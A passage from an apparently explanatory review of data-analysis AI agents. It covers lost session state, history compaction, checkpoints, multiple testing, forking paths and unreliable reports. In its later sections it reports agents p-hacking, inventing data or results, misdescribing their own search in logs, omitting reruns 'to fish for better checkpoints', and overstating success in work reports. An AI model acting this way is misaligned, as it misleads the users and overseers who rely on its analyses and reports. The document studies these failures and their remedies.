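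Accuracy also depended on the operation. Averaged over the five models, agents correctly answered 44.4% of requests that set up something new, 32.2% of updates, 28.5% of temporary changes and 22.2% of rollbacks. Rollbacks tend to come later in a session because they need an earlier state to return to, so the same decline over time may explain part of this pattern.

Codex, running GPT-5.5, sorted 3,207 wrong answers by cause. The share it attributed to session length ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group of these was errors carried over from earlier in the session, followed by cases where the agent picked or restored the wrong state. Failures to recall something from earlier were less common, so better memory alone would not be enough to prevent these errors. Three people relabelled 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with it on 81.5%.

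The harness causes part of the problem. On a sample of 12 sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 65.55% in Codex with high reasoning effort and 56.98% in the ReAct loop. Liao and colleagues ran LongDS again in September 2026 with their own ReAct loop. GPT-5.5 scored 47.14%, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's original score, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44.53%, almost 13 points above its result in the first paper. Comparisons of models across the two papers therefore mean little. Neither paper tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

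### Clearing the kernel

Old variables may cause late errors, so Xu and colleagues tested whether deleting them helps. In sessions with GPT-5.4, they cleared the kernel once but kept the history, so the agent could rebuild the tables it needed from its own earlier code. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining turns with accuracy in a run where they never cleared the kernel.

Clearing the kernel helped slightly in sessions where the uninterrupted run got less than 70% of those turns right, and did substantial harm in sessions where it got more than 70% right. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes bad variables when a session has gone wrong and useful ones when it is going well.

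That is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. A session that scored 20% partly through bad luck will tend to score higher on a second run, and one that scored 90% partly through good luck will tend to score lower, even if nobody clears anything. Running the uninterrupted sessions twice and grouping them by the first run would show how much of the effect is real. The result is also hard to use, because a harness has no measure of whether a session is going well.

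### Summarising the history

When a session gets too long for the context window, most harnesses have the model summarise it, then discard the original text and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Many harnesses do it well before the window is full, because models use long inputs less accurately even when the information they need is there. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends triggering compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

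In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much summarising an agent's history can reduce its success rate. They collected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. It then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The drop is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the test compressed the history severely and allowed the agent no more actions than the successful run had needed.

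The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% at three quarters, because everything the agent had found was in the history. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the finished code was in files. Data analysis falls between the two, because the cleaned table survives in the kernel or on disk, but the reason it leaves out certain rows may exist only in the conversation.

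Summaries are especially likely to lose instructions about what to leave alone, such as "Leave out trial accounts." *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 269 user instructions from real coding sessions appeared in the next summary. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

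Losses also accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, although the prompt asked the model to keep such rules. Salle and colleagues varied how early Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to summarise, and scores barely changed. A developer who watches only scores would therefore not notice the missing rules.

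Summaries of earlier results can be wrong as well as incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that some summaries presented tentative findings as settled, and that the agent then tended to stop early. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries drop exact numbers and exceptions to rules first. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) points out that a summary can preserve both an old value and its replacement, along with conclusions based on the old one.

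*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for data agents. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks. In one version of the experiment, a written memory replaced the history after every step, recording the goal, the finished work, the computed values with their evidence, and the open questions. On one benchmark, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values after each rewrite. Average accuracy changed by no more than two points for any group of models, and the strongest group (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) lost 2.0 points.

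The prompts became much smaller, but the bills rose by 20% to 80%. Every step needed an extra call to rewrite the memory, and the rewritten text no longer qualified for the discount on repeated input. Some agents also started checking the same result repeatedly. In one run, GPT-5.5 had its answer by the ninth call and then kept checking it for about 300 more actions.

Summarising only when the window fills would need far fewer extra calls than rewriting the memory at every step. Each task was also a single question. None of these experiments tests summarising in a data analysis session where the user keeps changing the definitions, and a lost instruction would do the most harm there.

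Dropping the oldest messages may work nearly as well as summarising them. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found this competitive at moderate lengths, in a setting where the agent could look up earlier information again. Agents that continued from a summary tended to lose their place in the task as well as facts. A data analysis agent can look up a column again, but not a definition that the user gave in a message the harness has since deleted.

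### Written state records

Another remedy is to store the state separately from the conversation. StateGuard adds a second, smaller model, a version of Qwen3-8B, that maintains a record while the main agent does the analysis. For each stage *k* the record is

*S*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *V*ₖ, *N*ₖ, *R*ₖ)

where *I* is the question, *C* the constraints, *V* the variables with their version numbers, *N* the conclusions and *R* the links to earlier stages. A link can mark a stage as continuing an earlier one, branching from it, combining several or making one invalid. Before the small model adds a stage to the record, it can run tests on the data and compare the agent's code with the request. If it finds a contradiction, it gives the agent a hint. If the contradiction remains, the harness deletes the faulty variables from the kernel, and after repeated failures it can return to an earlier valid state.

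On LongDS, the record raised GPT-5.5 from 47.14% to 54.12%, Kimi-K2.6 from 35.91% to 44.36% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 44.53% to 54.05%. Liao and colleagues then tested different versions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Version | LongDS score |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.53% |
| Second model gives hints but keeps no record | 40.77% |
| Second model keeps free-form notes | 43.16% |
| Structured record, second model not specially trained | 47.50% |
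| Structured record, second model trained for the job | 54.05% |

Free-form notes did not help, and hints without a record made results worse. The structure alone added three points, and most of the gain came from training the small model on about 3,000 example runs. A developer who just adds "keep a list of current definitions" to a prompt should therefore expect a gain of much less than ten points. Inherited errors remained common. The measure of error spread fell only from 62.6 to 56.7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer original mistakes.

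*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reached a similar result on long conversations, in cases where the right fact was in the model's context but the model used an outdated version. Keeping an explicit record of the state helped, but turning on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning did not, although that test had only 50 questions.

Keeping a record of earlier results does not ensure that an agent will act on them. In *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of long biological analyses, models often noticed a warning sign in the data and then chose a method that did not account for it. GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%.

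### Checkpoints and clean reruns

A checkpoint saves the kernel's variables for the harness to restore later. With one checkpoint per turn, the agent could answer turn 6 of the orders session by restoring the table from turn 1. *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (2026) describes NBRewind, a notebook system that reduces the overhead of checkpoints by saving only the variables that a cell may have changed. *Plainbook* (2026) describes a notebook that saves the state after every cell and always runs each cell from the state left by the one before it. In such a notebook, an agent could correct and rerun the currency conversion from the earlier section without converting the amounts twice.

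Rollback can restore variables, but Plainbook's checkpoints do not cover open files. The history would also still contain the undone code, so the harness would have to add a note that this code no longer applies. StateGuard includes rollback, but the comparison above does not isolate the effect of rollback.

A harness can also start a new kernel at the end of a session, run all the accepted code in order and compare the results with the agent's answers. This would expose a cell that ran twice, a variable left over from deleted code or a data file that had changed since the agent loaded it. It would miss the filter from turn 4, because the saved code includes it and would reproduce the same wrong March count. There seem to be no published measurements of how much checkpoints or clean reruns improve an agent's accuracy. Xu and colleagues' reset experiment did not measure this, because their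 agent had to rebuild its tables from memory of the conversation instead of rerunning saved code.

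## Testing the same data many times

An agent can load the right file, apply every definition and write correct scripts, and still report a pattern that arose by chance, because it looked at many results and kept a striking one. A clean rerun can confirm that the saved code produces the reported numbers, but it doesn't show how the agent chose that code.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, isolated this failure with simulated data. They generated trials of an imaginary job-support program that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants, and asked GPT-6-Luna, running in Codex, for one compelling and defensible finding from each. The agent reported a statistically significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets. When the researchers ran the agent's analysis code on new datasets without an effect, it found one only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often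 as a valid test should. The false findings therefore came from how the agent chose what to report, not from errors in its code.

### The calculation

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so one test of a nonexistent effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. With *k* independent tests, the chance that none of them does is 0.95ᵏ, and the chance of at least one false positive is

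1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Independent tests | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

The simulated trials measured nine outcomes, such as employment and earnings, at two dates each. If all 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The agent found something 98% of the time, which would take about 76 independent tests, so it probably also tried different groups of participants or different statistical models.

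A vague request can have the same effect on real data. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioral dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent ran every pairwise correlation and reported the strongest, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with only ten columns has 45 pairs. If no two columns were related and the tests were independent, at least one test would have a p-value of 0.019 or lower about 58% of the time.

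Most analyses of one dataset are correlated, so repeated testing raises the risk of a false positive less than it would with independent tests. Two correlated tests tend to produce a false positive on the same chance fluctuation, so the second adds little to the risk. In the extreme case, running the identical test ten times on the same data leaves the risk at 5%.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff analyze A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. One person asked it whether a version showed a significant effect in any 7-day period. A 28-day test contains 22 such periods. If the tests of those periods were independent, they would produce at least one false positive 68% of the time, but neighboring periods share six of their seven days. Four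 of the periods don't overlap, and testing only those would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time, so the true rate is between 19% and 68%.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even when the tests are correlated, though the correction is then stricter than necessary. It also works only if every test is counted.

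### Forking paths

Trying analyses until one gives the desired result and reporting only that one is called p-hacking. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a less obvious problem they called the garden of forking paths. As *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarizes their argument, a reported p-value can be invalid even if the analyst ran only one test, because the analyst chose that test after seeing the data.

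Suppose an agent studies whether a higher minimum wage changed employment, when in truth it had no effect (an example adapted from Gunsilius and colleagues). The agent prints the change in employment for teenagers and adults, two groups of equal size, sees a bigger change among teenagers, and tests only them. It would have tested adults instead if their employment had changed more, so the chance of a false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if it had run both tests and reported the more significant one. Counting the tests in the log would not reveal this problem, because the log contains only one.

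A data analysis agent makes choices like this constantly, because the loop has it look at each result before choosing the next step. Often this is harmless because the agent is only learning how the data is recorded, for example that −1 means "missing" in the orders file. Such a choice does harm when it depends on the result under test, for instance if the agent compares the p-values with and without the −1 rows and keeps the lower one. Theorists use the term "adaptive data analysis" for a chain of analyses in which earlier results shape later ones. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that it can lead an analyst to fit the noise in a dataset even if no single step looks wrong.

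### Thousands of agents, three datasets

People also analyze the same data in different ways. In one study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with agents. They used the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and US election surveys, which they used to test whether TV news makes people's policy views match their ideology more closely. Each agent received one dataset, one hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and had to decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. The agents were ReAct loops with a persistent Python session, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or one of two Qwen3 models.

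The researchers also varied the instructions, from a skeptical persona to one told to maximize the evidence for the hypothesis by any means. A separate auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own prompt, read the full trajectory of each run and rejected runs with invalid methods or made-up results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
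| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest support | 53% |
| Maximize support by any means | 57% |

Even among the runs that passed, some estimates for the TV news question were negative and others positive. The agents differed in which variables they controlled for, how they calculated uncertainty and whether they combined survey years.

Agents told to maximize support for the hypothesis declared it supported in a larger share of runs than skeptical agents did, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference. Results also varied by model, especially on the soccer and programming data. The auditor narrowed the gap between instructions but did not eliminate it, so an agent can search for a result and still produce an analysis that looks acceptable.

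The two search prompts were extreme. They told agents to explore and test on the same data, and not to correct for the number of tests. The result shows how far instructions can push these models, not what they do for an ordinary user.

### When the agent only has a belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used a milder prompt. They gave each agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told it to analyze the data rigorously. The questions were about immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its finding. They ran 20 agents for each of two beliefs on each question, for a total of 160 runs.

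Agents with opposite beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. When the immigration figures were shuffled among countries and years, so that any link to welfare attitudes was due to chance, a gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

Because the harness logged all 100 models, the researchers could see how the gap developed. It was close to zero in the first round, widened as agents chose new models in light of earlier results, and widened further with the final choice. In one case, two agents got nearly the same small negative estimate from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration views recorded a consistent negative effect. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and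 added controls. Either response is defensible, but the agents' beliefs determined which results they checked further.

Reviewers could not reliably catch this. GPT-5.4, in Codex, found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of them, and a majority passed 31 (78%), though reviewers often disagreed. All reviewers received a summary of the chosen analysis, but not the 99 that the agent left out.

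The effect of an agent's stated beliefs seems to depend on the model's generation. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts on a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 they got much the same result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent with a pro- or anti-immigration persona reported a significant result that matched its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also found effects in 97 of 99 datasets that had none, so a model that ignores a stated belief can still give the user a finding when the user asks for one.

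### Asking for a result

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared a belief with an explicit request on the same immigration question. Each agent ran 20 times under each instruction, and the researchers recorded how often it concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
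|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude's estimates barely changed between the neutral instruction and the request for fitting results, but its conclusions did. The average share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the range of chance. Under the neutral instruction, half of Claude's reports applied a rule from the agent's plan, such as declaring support only if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the request for fitting results, two of 20 did. The agent mostly omitted the rule rather than loosening it. Comparing the estimates across runs would not have revealed this.

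When given a fixed hypothesis and no hint of a preferred answer, both agents usually reported that the data did not support the hypothesis, as did most human teams. So neither agent seems to search for significance regardless of the task.

But an open-ended request can be enough to start a search for a significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data without effects and asked for one compelling finding. The prompt also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The researchers also shuffled or invented the treatment in data from three real studies, and GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding on 97% of those datasets.

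An agent's own account of its search can be unreliable. In another test, GPT-6-Luna prepared a brief on immigration for a pro-immigration think tank. It tested six attitudes to welfare and wrote in its log that the extra tests were a check of breadth and would not affect its decision. But it then reported the attitude with "the clearest negative estimate".

In everyday use, the pressure comes from the user. Daley and colleagues found sessions in which Meta's agent recommended removing days with unfavorable readings. One user said a result would be significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to exclude that date. Daley and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They point out that analysts used to run out of time for such searches, but an agent returns each new comparison in seconds.

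### Overfitting a validation score

A loop that improves a predictive model has the same problem even if nobody calculates a p-value. The agent trains the model on part of the data and measures accuracy on rows it has set aside, called the validation set. It then changes the model and keeps the change if accuracy rises. Each measurement depends partly on chance, so the loop tends to keep changes that did well by luck.

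Suppose the validation set has 1,000 rows and every version of the model has a true accuracy of 80%. The measured accuracy then varies by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 points from version to version. The best score climbs with the number of versions, although no version is better than any other:

| Versions tried | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 80.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |

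With only 100 validation rows, the best of 50 versions would score about 89%. The table's figures are for independent versions, but real versions of a model make mostly the same predictions, so the gain from luck is smaller.

Changing one model step by step has the same flaw. If a change alters 50 of the 1,000 predictions and each alteration is equally likely to help or hurt, the score rises 44% of the time, falls 44% of the time and otherwise stays the same. The loop keeps the changes that raised the score by chance and builds on them. The stopping rule from an earlier section, which ends the loop after three rounds without a better score, limits the wasted rounds but leaves the final score too high.

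The remedy is to hold out a third part of the data, the test set, which the harness uses once, after the loop has ended. The report should give the score on this set. If the agent reads the test score and then tries to improve the model, the test set becomes another validation set.

### Fixing the plan in advance

The most direct remedy is preregistration, which means writing down the whole analysis before looking at the results. It prevents forking paths because no result can influence the choice of test. It also keeps the test's full ability to detect real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment to their simulated trials, a test fixed in advance found it 78.8% of the time.

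The plan has to cover nearly every choice in the analysis. Bertran and colleagues fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and their agents still reached opposite conclusions. Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity in one version of their experiment, and agents with opposite beliefs still differed by a similar amount. The remaining choices, such as which rows to drop and how to calculate the uncertainty, were enough to produce these differences.

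A plan is also hard to enforce. The Claude agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment could omit their own decision rule, and nothing stopped the run. For studies that rely on a language model, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can run a released model as often as they like, revise the analysis until it works, and register it afterward. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which nobody can run yet. The same problem arises when the data are already on the user's disk. An agent can finish an analysis in 15 minutes, before the plan is written, so a plan dated earlier than the report proves little.

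A harness could make the order verifiable by controlling access to the data. It could first give the agent the data with the outcome column shuffled, so that the agent can find codes such as −1, repair its joins and debug its script without learning about the answer. It would then save the script and run it once on the real column. These studies did not test such a harness, and it would not suit a user who has no particular question yet.

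### Held-out data

If the question comes from the data, the agent can explore some of the rows and test its finding on the rest. The 4.1% to 5.9% false positive rate on new datasets shows that this works when the agent has not already used the second set.

Holding out data reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A trial large enough to detect an effect 80% of the time would detect it only about 51% of the time with half the participants. The held-out rows also lose their value if the agent tests ten findings on them and reports the best. The harness has to store these rows where the agent cannot open them.

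Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout allows repeated use by limiting what each look reveals. The analyst never sees the held-out rows and can only ask for numbers, such as the accuracy of a model:

```
function answer(question):
    a = question(training_data)
    b = question(holdout_data)
    if |a - b| > threshold + noise:
        budget = budget - 1
        return b + noise
    return a
```

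If a model scores 83% on the training data and 82.5% on the holdout, the analyst gets 83% back and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If it scores 90% and 81%, the analyst gets roughly 81%, which exposes the overfitting. Only answers that expose overfitting use up the budget, so the analyst can ask many questions as long as few of them overfit. The method suits an agent because a harness can answer its questions automatically. But it needs enough rows for the differences to be detectable above the noise, and it does not work if the agent can run free-form code on the held-out rows.

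### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on a property that human analysts lack: a harness can reset an agent and run it again from the same starting point. The method leaves the original analysis alone and estimates afterward how strongly the choice depended on the result:

1. Take the analysis code the agent ended up with and run it on many random subsets of the data. Sort the subsets into those where the p-value is as low as the original one or lower, and those where it is higher.
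2. Start a fresh agent, with the original prompt, on subsets from both groups, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.
3. Calculate the selection multiplier *λ*, the probability of choosing the analysis when its p-value is that low, divided by the overall probability of choosing it.
4. Multiply the original p-value by *λ*.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whatever the result, *λ* is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. For the think-tank brief, fresh agents chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsets with a low p-value and in 32 of 500 other subsets. That gives *λ* = 2.42 and raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

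On the simulated trials, the correction cut the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But it detected the real 6.2-point effect only 49.5% of the time, far less often than the test fixed in advance. Reaching 5.1% also took 640 replays per finding, which would cost about $1,075 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent. In 19 of 99 cases, no replay chose the original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate. The method also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing any results, which rules out most conversations in which the user asks follow-up questions.

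Agents sometimes correct for multiple testing on their own. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agent also chose which tests to count after looking at the data.

### Running many analyses and reporting them all

Another remedy is to run every reasonable analysis instead of choosing one. A specification curve shows the estimates side by side, so that a reader can see whether a conclusion depends on a few choices. Few researchers had time to write hundreds of analyses, but agents can do it. After removing those with major errors, Miao and colleagues had 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, of which 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one analysis would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

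They also propose an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. It is twice the share of analyses that are at least as far out in the same direction. Among 811 analyses that other agents considered on the think-tank question, about 12% were at least as negative as the one in the brief, so its m-value is 0.23. Several numbers are now available for that one finding:

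| Number | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.012 | How rare the result would be by chance if the agent had chosen the analysis in advance |
| Replay correction | 0.030 | The same, allowing for how the agent chose |
| Bonferroni correction for the six attitudes | 0.074 | The same, allowing for six tests |
| m-value | 0.23 | How unusual the result is among other analyses of the same data |

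The first two are significant at the 5% level and the third is not. The Bonferroni correction is probably too strict here because the six attitudes are related. The m-value doesn't measure evidence for an effect, so it can't settle the matter. It also depends on which agents supplied the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme views would make an extreme result look more ordinary.

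### Logging the abandoned paths

A harness records the whole trajectory, so it can keep the analyses that an agent tried and dropped. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions at Meta for searches across metrics or time periods, days excluded after the fact, and tests extended after someone saw the results. An agent may look anywhere when debugging, but the decision to launch a product should be based on metrics, criteria and a duration fixed beforehand.

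Because raw logs are hard to read in bulk, Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to extract the decisions from a large set of analyses without predefined categories. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to the scripts of 19 human teams. It found 317 forks, or points where analyses made different choices, but most were rare. Only 17 were both common and contested. Even with two options each, 17 forks would allow up to 131,072 combinations.

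The fork most closely linked to the agents' verdicts was how they estimated the standard errors, the measure of uncertainty behind the p-value. A reader might skip such a technical choice. Together, the forks predicted only part of the variation in verdicts, and the link may not be causal because the agents did not choose their options at random.

Balaji and colleagues also found that 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so auditors should read the code. That figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. The number of forks found also varied from 281 to 317 across repeated runs on the same input, though the common forks were stable.

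A more basic limit is that logs contain only the tests an agent ran, not the ones it would have run if the data had looked different, so they can't reveal the choice between teenagers and adults. Selection between sessions can also go unrecorded, because a user can start twenty runs, keep the one with the best result and delete the others, unless the organization stores the logs where users can't remove them.

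### The case for cheap repetition

Bertran and colleagues argue that agents' ability to produce many analyses could also help with the problem. People rarely record the attempts they discard when they analyze a dataset, so readers see only one analysis. Getting 29 teams to analyze the same data takes months or years, but agents can repeat an analysis overnight and show how much the answer depends on choices the original report left open. The researchers tried this by giving agents one human team's written method from the soccer study and letting them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the team's undocumented choices had not driven its result.

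Comparing agents with people also weakens the idea that agents created this problem. Miao and colleagues placed 897 analyses by human researchers on their map, which cost about $100 to make. Of the significant human analyses, 40% fell among the most extreme 5% of analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant ones. This points to selective reporting by the human teams, but part of the difference may arise because agents and people explore different analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of agent and human models and found no pair in which the two were identical. The agents also chose a narrower set of countries than the human teams did.

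A narrow spread among agents therefore doesn't prove that an answer is right, because they may all share a wrong assumption, as in the order-value example. A wide spread is more informative, because it shows that the data alone don't determine the answer. The spread is only meaningful if the user decides on the number of runs beforehand and keeps every run. Bertran and colleagues also recommend publishing the prompts, because changing the instructions moved their agents' conclusions by up to 66 points.

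## Reporting the result

After its last piece of code has run, the agent writes the report that the user reads. In the order-value example, it reported 94.95, which matched the printed output, even though the run had averaged in 50 codes for missing values. Other reports don't match the run. The basic loop doesn't prevent this, because the harness passes the model's last message to the user without comparing it with the trajectory.

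| What happened in the run | What the user may read |
|---|---|
| Every attempt to train a model crashed | "The model is 87% accurate." |
| A file would not open, so the agent typed in plausible values | Averages presented as results from that file |
| Training timed out, and the agent switched to a simpler method | Results presented as those of the requested method |
| The agent cleaned two of three files and stopped | "I cleaned all three files." |
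| The code printed averages for 2022 and 2023 | The 2022 average, labeled 2023 |

### Numbers without a proper source

*DSAEval* (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 641 data science problems. Each agent worked in a notebook and then wrote a report, which two other models graded. The researchers also read failed runs and found four main kinds of failure. Three were code that kept crashing, badly chosen neural networks, and data that the agent couldn't load. In the fourth, which they call "result hallucination and failure masking", some agents reported accuracy figures, settings or models that their code had never produced, which made a failed run look complete.

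DSAEval gives no count for this fourth kind because none of its seven categories covers unsupported claims. The graders' comments on 8,308 imperfect runs mention incomplete coverage of the request in 52.1% of cases, weak interpretation of results or charts in 41.8%, and misunderstood data in 39.2%. A run can have several of these problems.

The graders also had to mark whether each report matched its code, but the only mismatch marked in the three published examples is doubtful. MiMo-V2-Flash had forecast a wind turbine's output, and the grader wrote that the code had not produced the forecast errors in the report. But most of the grader's explanation is about how far those errors were from the reference answer. The grader seems to have confused a number that the code didn't produce with a number that was wrong.

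The test's instructions may have encouraged made-up results. They limited each session to 20 steps, required a fixed report format and told the agent not to omit numeric results. The format had no place for a failed step, so an agent whose model never trained had to either break the format or report a number that did not come from that model.

An agent can also invent data and then analyze it properly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a MiniMax-M3 agent that was combining results from published trials. The tool it used to read one trial returned a message that the numbers were in images it couldn't read and that it would not estimate them. The agent then wrote its own values into the code, based on hints in the text and an assumed baseline, and calculated effect sizes and confidence intervals from them. It did label this step a "reconstruction", and the researchers call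 such cases rare. But every number in its results came from code that ran, so a check that only tests whether code produced the numbers would pass this report.

Most unsupported numbers may not be invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 research papers that nine agents wrote about open problems in physics, chemistry and other sciences. A judge model passed only 21 of them for research integrity: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. No papers by the other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, passed. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, so it may have favored its own work. When the researchers regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers.

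Two annotators then labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest were not in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

### Overstated success

Claims without numbers, such as "the dates are now correct", can be just as unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 randomly chosen work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the run's records contradicted or did not support.

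Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, each of which the agent admitted was wrong after a user challenged it. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that its fix ensured the tables in a database existed, but its code had skipped every command because each one began with a comment. The developer found out when the same errors came back. Because users had challenged every claim in the set, it overrepresents mistakes that users notice. A wrong sales total produces no error message, so an analyst would have less reason to challenge it.

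A report can also mislead without containing a false number. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

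Both agents nevertheless implied success in their write-ups. They had repeated almost identical training runs, so a lucky run could raise the score, and their transcripts show that they recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Both agents also described the new methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

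GPT-6 Astra got a higher score on the same task by rebuilding part of the human method, which was probably in its training data. It didn't mention the method either. A program that checked the numbers in these write-ups against the logs might find nothing wrong, because the write-ups are misleading in what they omit.

### A clinical analysis from question to conclusion

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) covers a whole analysis, which makes it possible to separate mistakes in the report from mistakes in the work behind it. The researchers used public data from a published study of neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The data cover 7,802 eyes (patients, according to the abstract) and 118,255 visits to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The study's own code provided reference results.

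The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes. In Chat, the model could not run scripts by itself. In Code, it wrote and ran them on the user's computer. In Cowork, the most autonomous mode, it could choose its own programming language and approach.

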